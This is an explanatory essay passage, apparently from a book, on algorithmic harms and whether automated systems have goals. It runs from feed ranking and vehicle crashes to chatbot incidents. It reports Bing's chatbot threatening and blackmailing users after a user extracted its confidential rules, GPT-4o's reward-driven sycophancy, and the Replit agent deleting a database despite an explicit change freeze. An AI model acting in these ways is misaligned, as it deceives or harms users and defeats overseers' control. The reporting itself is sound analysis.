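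Amazon's hiring tool used resemblance to past résumés as a proxy for the ability to do the job. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a tool that looks for this resemblance is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. Companies are tempted to use past decisions as training data because they have plenty of them, but the system learns to imitate any unfairness in those decisions.

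Amazon made the programs neutral towards the particular terms it had found, but the people who spoke to Reuters said there was no guarantee against the models discriminating in other ways. The health algorithm is a good reason to take that worry seriously, because it was biased even though it never received patients' race. Removing an input does not change the objective, and training can use any other input that carries similar information. Obermeyer and colleagues made much more progress by changing the label.

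By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team because the tool was biased, recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and produced results that seemed almost random.

It is also unclear whether the tool harmed any applicants. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is good evidence of how a system can learn from biased records, but it is little help in estimating how many women missed out on jobs because of the tool.

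Dastin opens by saying that the recruiting engine "did not like women". Readers understand the phrase, but it suggests that the engine had an attitude, when a lower score for certain words is enough to explain the reported facts.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Social media companies want to keep their users interested, but that aim is too vague to rank posts by. Most platforms therefore rank them by predicted engagement, meaning actions they can count, such as likes, comments and shares.

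In late 2017 Facebook's users were doing less of all three, as Metz reported for CNN Business from internal documents. In January 2018 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would emphasise interaction with friends and family more. He said this would be better for people's well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to describe how it assigned points. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other. Before that adjustment, a post with 200 likes would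 earn 200 points, and a post with ten likes and ten significant comments would earn 310, even if all ten comments were angry.

The change partly worked as planned. Time on Facebook fell, the decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But Facebook's data scientists wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that its most divisive posts were doing best. One of them, a list of things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race.

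Publishers and politicians also adapted their posts to the change. According to a 2019 internal report, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result. The table of six posts has a fixed set of options, but on Facebook people noticed that posts like F were winning and wrote more of them.

This evidence is weakened by the sources' interests. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had a commercial reason to complain, and the parties were describing their own behaviour to a company they wanted to influence. Outside data was consistent with their accounts, though. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip, which found that articles on divisive topics had become more prominent. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades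 before the platform existed, which is true but does not address the narrower charge that the ranking rewarded anger.

Facebook's staff also proposed fixes. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further along a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that weakening this part would reduce false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for civic and health information. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, by her account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

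Facebook probably did not foresee the anger in 2018. By 2020 its researchers had explained the problem to its chief executive, so what followed is harder to call an accident.

### What experiments with feeds have found

Researchers have tested two things that internal memos can't establish: how much a ranking formula changes what people see, and how much that changes their politics. Most of these tests were on Twitter, now called X.

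*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users in February 2023 with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. The ranked posts were angrier and more hostile to political opponents, and readers felt worse about the other side after reading them. Users liked the ranked posts slightly more overall but liked the ranked political posts less than the recent ones, so engagement was a poor proxy, at least for politics, for what people said they wanted.

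Asking people what they want is also an imperfect solution. Reordering the posts by users' stated preferences made the feed less angry and less partisan, but mostly by removing posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

People's immediate reactions to a feed may not last. In a large study during the 2020 American election, academics working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Those users engaged less, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

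In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to use either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that people who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average). People who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns ranking off could therefore miss an effect that happened earlier. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation (disliking the other party and favouring one's own).

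Researchers have changed these feelings more successfully by targeting particular posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. Moving posts with partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed made people about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more of them made people about 2.5 degrees colder. Political posts as a whole attracted more engagement than other posts, but the hostile ones did not attract more than moderate ones, which is some evidence against the theory that engagement ranking favours hostility in particular.

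Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 election, they assigned 9,386 people to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted things like constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

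More surprisingly, people with altered feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook but 0.32 minutes more on X. If X's ranking had been maximising time on the site, researchers with a browser extension should not have been able to increase that time. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so we do not know whether the same would happen on phones.

Part of the explanation may be which actions X counts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts the ranking promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15). Replies are a likely cause. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted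 like, and people often reply to posts because they object to them. Democrats, in particular, tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values.

The researchers say this mechanism still needs a causal test. In a repeat of the study, the ranking matched Republicans' values very slightly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) gives the mechanism some causal support. In a controlled experiment, rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation.

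These effects on attitudes are small. But the experiments changed what individuals saw while everyone else's feed stayed the same, so they could not measure whether a ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts. That was one of the main harms Facebook's own researchers had described.

### Whether the algorithm wanted engagement

People often sum up this history by saying that the algorithm wanted engagement. But a typical engagement-ranked feed works like this:

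1. A trained model estimates how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it, share it and so on.
2. A formula multiplies each estimate by a weight that people have chosen and adds up the results.
3. The software puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

Training makes the estimates in step 1 more accurate. It rewards a correct prediction that someone will ignore a post as much as a correct prediction that they will share it. The preference for engagement comes from steps 2 and 3, which people wrote. The health algorithm is a clearer case, since it predicted high costs without doing anything to cause them, and nobody would say it wanted costs to be high.

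The feed has a little agency, because it selects posts for their predicted effects on the user. On Dennett's view, "it wants replies" might be acceptable shorthand, since it helps to predict which post will come first. But someone who wants replies and can't get them one way will try another. If X removed the reply button, this software would go on sorting posts by the same formula rather than look for a different way to start arguments.

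Optimisation during training is different from the pursuit of a goal during use. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts a system until some measure improves. A system pursues a goal in use if it compares possible actions by their effects and changes its approach when something gets in the way. A spam filter is trained to make fewer errors, but it does not pursue that goal in use because it only sorts mail. A chess program with hand-written rules pursues a win in every game without any training. The Q-learning pricing programs did some of both.

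Some systems trained to improve a measure may also try to improve it once people start using them, but showing this requires separate evidence. Using "optimising" for both the training and the later behaviour makes it easy to assume that one implies the other.

If someone argues with a post, the platform records the reply and retrains the model on it, and the feed then shows them more posts of that kind. Epstein and colleagues call this a flywheel. The loop runs partly through the user's own reactions and the company's decision to keep learning from them. No part of the software needs a plan, even though over several months the result could look like a deliberate effort to make the user angry.

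Some people did want engagement, including the executives who would not accept a fix that reduced it. Hilbert distinguishes a goal, which is what the function contains, from an intention, which is the human act of choosing that goal and endorsing it. He argues that every output of a machine learning system can be traced to layers of human intention. This is a modern version of Samuel's view that a machine's apparent intentions are really its programmer's.

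This is right about where the objectives came from, and Hilbert accepts that people rarely intend the harmful output itself. But intending an objective is easily confused with intending its results. The health algorithm's developers deliberately chose to predict the cost of care, but they did not choose the difference between cost and need, and they don't seem to have known that it was larger for one group of patients than for another.

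## Cars and aircraft that acted on wrong information, 2018 to 2026

Software in a car or an airliner can brake, steer or push the nose down within seconds of a sensor reading, without a human command, whereas a ranked feed affects people only through what they read and write. If the software misinterprets the reading, somebody may die before anyone notices the mistake. These vehicles also record what their sensors detect and how the software responds, so investigators can often reconstruct a crash in detail.

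### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The Guardian essay *Franken-algorithms* (2018) suggested that nobody might ever know whether poor programming, too little training or overconfidence was to blame. It also quoted a veteran programmer who felt that people had "lost agency" to their code.

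The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's own data to explain the crash almost second by second. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane.

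Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It also had no expectation that a pedestrian might cross the road away from a marked crossing. The car was travelling at about 44 mph as the software made these predictions about Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
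|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

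Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Her earlier positions could have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, but the software repeatedly started over as if she were a new object. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds there was no longer room.

Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false detections would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely without exceeding Uber's limits on braking. Otherwise it would slow down gently and sound an alarm. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

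The delay probably made less difference than the earlier mistakes. Uber's limits allowed braking to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. A calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had begun braking at that rate 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. By contrast, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and started to brake more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

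The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched this system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Like AECL with the Therac-25, Uber had removed a working safeguard and relied on new software that did not fully replace it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

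Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of the road, and Uber had trained them for this hazard but had left it out of its software.

The car had some agency, in the narrow sense that it selected a path by predicting what other things on the road would do, and nobody told it to keep going. But the NTSB could explain the collision from the labels, the discarded positions and the braking rules, without supposing that the car wanted anything.

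### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could have made its controls lighter as its nose rose towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Aviation rules do not allow this, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS also made the MAX feel similar enough to the previous model that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

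*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), gives the most detailed account of an aircraft acting on wrong information. It covers Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Engineers had replaced the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT thought a repair company had most likely miscalibrated it.

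Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move it further at low speeds, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two activations without correction would move it the full distance.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. Using the switches also reset MCAS, which moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the sensor's angle reading was still high. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot moved it back 1.5, the stabiliser would be 1 degree out of position, and after four such rounds it would be 4 degrees out. Boeing had assumed that pilots would undo the whole movement every time.

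MCAS kept acting because of a five-second timer and a sensor that kept giving the same wrong reading, though to the pilots this could easily have felt like a struggle with an opponent. Their use of the switches allowed MCAS to act again. If they had left the switches alone, it would have stopped after one movement, but they would then have had to hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

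#### How Boeing came to rely on one sensor

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" failure, which is less serious than a "hazardous" one. A hazardous rating would have required a detailed analysis of how the system could fail, and KNKT thought Boeing should then have avoided relying on a single sensor.

The rating depended on simulator tests. Boeing tested a movement of 0.6 degrees but not 2.5, and did not test repeated activations or a false sensor reading. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to correct each one. Following official guidance, Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight within three seconds. The night before the crash, another crew encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it.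 They then cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, moved the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

The crew of flight 610 knew much less than they should have. The earlier captain's report left out the most alarming symptoms, and the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing had found this mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in 2020.

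The false reading also made the control column vibrate, which warns of a stall, and triggered messages that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column would have interrupted a nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing had disabled this feature on the MAX while MCAS was operating, because it would have stopped MCAS from working.

The captain kept the aircraft under control by repeatedly using the switches. He then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed, and the first officer's corrections were too small. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75.

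On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX with 157 people on board crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Its left sensor had failed shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020) gives the death toll of the two accidents as 346.

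Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. MCAS was a fixed program that could only repeat the same movement when the pilots resisted, so it had much less ability to choose between actions than Uber's car.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the lights, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, braked hard, ran over her and stopped.

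The car then began to move again. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and Exponent concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

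Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a car that stops in traffic may cause another crash. As in Tempe, the car followed a rule that was reasonable for a different situation. An attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit someone and stayed where they were, or got out to look. Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one.

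Cruise's conduct after the crash was harder to excuse. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. At several meetings, staff didn't mention that the car had dragged the woman. They played a video of the incident and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections may have prevented some officials from seeing the dragging. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted the dragging.

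California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise's employees had meant to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The dispute about intention concerned only what people at Cruise had said and written, not whether the car had meant to drag anyone.

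### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Blaming a computer for Robodebt shifts blame the other way, from people to a machine.

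In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor in the Uber case found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year, another prosecutor's office charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

But Vasquez had a real chance to prevent Herzberg's death. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show, and that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was checking work messages on another phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

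It also criticised Uber at length. Research has consistently found that people are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and that the more reliable it is, the less likely they are to notice a failure. Uber had nevertheless cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the cameras pointed at the operators. The company had no safety division. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, so she is not a pure example of what Elish describes. Elish's idea better describes the criminal case, because prosecutors charged only the person with the least power over how Uber ran its tests.

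Pilots of the MAX were in a worse position than Vasquez, because Boeing relied on them to compensate for a failed sensor but had not told them about the software that would act on its readings. After the first crash, Boeing pointed out that an existing procedure would have stopped the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew tried this procedure and cut the power to the motor, but they were flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, and MCAS activated again.

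Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian pilots contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report gave MCAS as the probable cause. The American and French investigators then published their own comments, a step Flightradar24 calls highly unusual. The NTSB (2023) objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* describes the French view that the crew were already losing control during the first two minutes, before MCAS activated. They had also left the engines at take-off power, which is why the aircraft was flying so fast.

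These criticisms may be right, but they do little to excuse Boeing, whose safety case assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. If two crews in five months did not, the assumption was a poor one. Public blame also shifted away from the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration. Only Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, stood trial. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the regulator about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

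Cruise's car had no safety driver to blame, so regulators went straight to the company, the obvious target apart from the driver who had hit the woman first and fled. Removing the safety driver takes away a possible safeguard as well as a person who would be convenient to prosecute.

### Crashes and recalls since 2025

These cases are a poor guide to how dangerous driverless cars are in general. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a 2025 study, Waymo's researchers compared the first 56.7 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which used insurance claims instead of crash reports, found 92% fewer injury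 claims over 25.3 million miles.

Waymo took part in both studies, so it is reasonable to want independent confirmation. But American companies must report serious driverless crashes to the federal regulator, which makes it difficult to hide many of them. Modest errors in the estimates also could not explain such large differences. It seems very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets.

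The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Road accidents in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause, on average, less than one death in 56.7 million miles. That distance is too short to show an improvement, even for a much safer car. The results also apply only to Waymo's software in the places where Waymo has used it. Uber's 2018 test software had the same general purpose but was far less capable.

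A car can be safer on average and still have a serious fault. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because they might drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such incidents, including some after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them.

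These recalls are usually software updates that don't require a visit to a garage. One correction can reach every car within days, whereas human drivers each have to learn from their own mistakes. But until Waymo corrects a fault, every car with that software has it, much as one bad rule in MiDAS applied to every claimant in Michigan.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and the child had only minor injuries. Waymo estimated, using a computer model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time, which Waymo's comparison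 does not address.

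## Chatbots and coding assistants, 2023 to 2025

Investigators had to reconstruct the crashes in Tempe and the Java Sea from recorded data, because the car and the airliner had no means of explaining their behavior. Chatbots can generate text explaining theirs. From 2023, the record of a failure often included messages in which the system described its own feelings, motives or mistakes, and people were tempted to treat these messages as testimony.

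A language model calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a chatbot, the text is laid out like a script, with lines for the user and the assistant. The model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and fear, so it can produce "I am afraid" whether or not anything inside it resembles fear.

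*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates the problem with a guessing game. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers, say a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. Unless it kept hidden notes, the chatbot had never settled on a teapot, so "I was thinking of a teapot" does not report an earlier choice.

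### Bing's declarations of love and threats

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave selected users a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on a model from OpenAI. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with it for two hours. Its messages repeatedly said that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, and they returned to the subject of love after he asked for help buying a rake.

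Other users got threats. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), a German student, Marvin von Hagen, got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules. Five days after he posted them on Twitter, he asked the chatbot what it knew about him, and the reply called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, received a message that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and then disappeared from the screen.

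Microsoft had a similar problem in 2016, when it withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist abuse.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, traced the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions. According to the post, this happened because very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, and cleared the earlier text before each new conversation. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the company soon raised the limits to six and 60.

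Shanahan and colleagues interpret Bing's behaviour as role-play by a model that has no true self beneath the parts it plays. Novels and films contain many rejected lovers, and many computers that attack people to protect themselves. Once a conversation starts to resemble one of these stories, the most likely continuation is more of the same. Roose had asked the chatbot about the dark desires of its "shadow self". Von Hagen's question probably led the chatbot to search the web and find his posts about extracting its secrets.

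Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that these systems were alien, with inscrutable motives, and that training them to be polite only put a smiling mask on them. He was right that nobody had written code for this behaviour or could list what else an unusual prompt might bring out. But a system can be unpredictable without having motives, and Wiener's checkers programs are an example.

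Role-play explains more of the details, including why the messages followed such familiar plots. Microsoft's repair fits either explanation, because clearing the text would stop a pattern from building up and would also remove a goal that existed only within one conversation. Bing could not hack or blackmail anyone, so nobody could find out whether it would have acted on its threats.

Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from the idea of role-play. A chatbot that plays a threatened machine, and has access to email or a bank account, could do as much harm as a person who really was under threat. They were writing mainly about models that had not yet had the additional training companies use to make them helpful, and they say it is unclear how well the comparison holds after that training.

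### Moffatt v Air Canada

A chatbot can also cause a loss with an ordinary sentence. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver. The website's chatbot replied that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but its message linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

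Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are his summary of an argument that Air Canada never properly explained, so the airline may not have meant to claim that the chatbot was legally separate.

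Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly misleading someone who reasonably relies on the information and loses money as a result. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

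The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A language model may have made up the policy, or an employee may have put a wrong answer into a script. Rivers did not need to know which, or to decide whether the chatbot had goals. Treating the chatbot like a member of staff would have done little to help Air Canada, since companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

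*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a support chatbot for the coding tool Cursor that answered customers under the name Sam. It attributed a login bug to a nonexistent rule limiting customers to one device, and some customers reported cancelling their subscriptions.

### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

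OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and the developers' software rates each one by combining reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The software then adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

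A new signal can change the outcome. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 on the main signal and 9 on users' ratings.

| Reply | Main signal | Users' thumbs | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

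Training favours the frank reply when thumbs-up ratings count for 20% of the score, but the flattering one when they count for 50%, even though the replies are the same. A thumbs-up is a poor proxy for a good answer here, much as comments were a poor measure of the quality of the post that insulted its readers.

OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users, measured responses such as how often they pressed thumbs-up, and found that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

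OpenAI also wrote that the update "aimed to please the user". The model did consistently agree with people, and its replies depended on what each user had written, but a habit of agreeing is enough to explain this. As with the ranked feeds, training a system towards a measure does not show that the system pursues it in use, and OpenAI did not describe testing whether the model changed its approach with users who found flattery irritating. A habit of agreeing is also enough to make the model dangerous to someone in a crisis, and several American states have since sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT.

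### Grok's changed instructions

A model's behaviour can change without more training. On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on X, praised Adolf Hitler and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. xAI blamed an update to the software that supplied Grok with its instructions, and said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. The update had been active for 16 hours.

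xAI looked for the cause with experiments that included ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. According to its explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison, 2025), three lines in Grok's instructions were responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, and to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. These lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other instructions and to repeat the hatred already present in a thread. Microsoft had noticed its model copying users' tone two years earlier, but Grok was instructed to do so.

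xAI removed the faulty code and deleted the antisemitic posts. Its explanation makes hidden motives unnecessary, since the same model behaved differently when a few sentences changed. But xAI investigated itself, and it had an interest in blaming a stray piece of code. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. That change does not look like an accident. Czopek adds that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. The instructions may have been enough to set off the behaviour, but only in a model that could already write praise of Hitler.

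### The Replit deletion

Ten days later, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that an AI agent had deleted his company's database. He had been testing Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and his written instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", as Hackaday (2025) reports, but the agent ran a database command that wiped the data.

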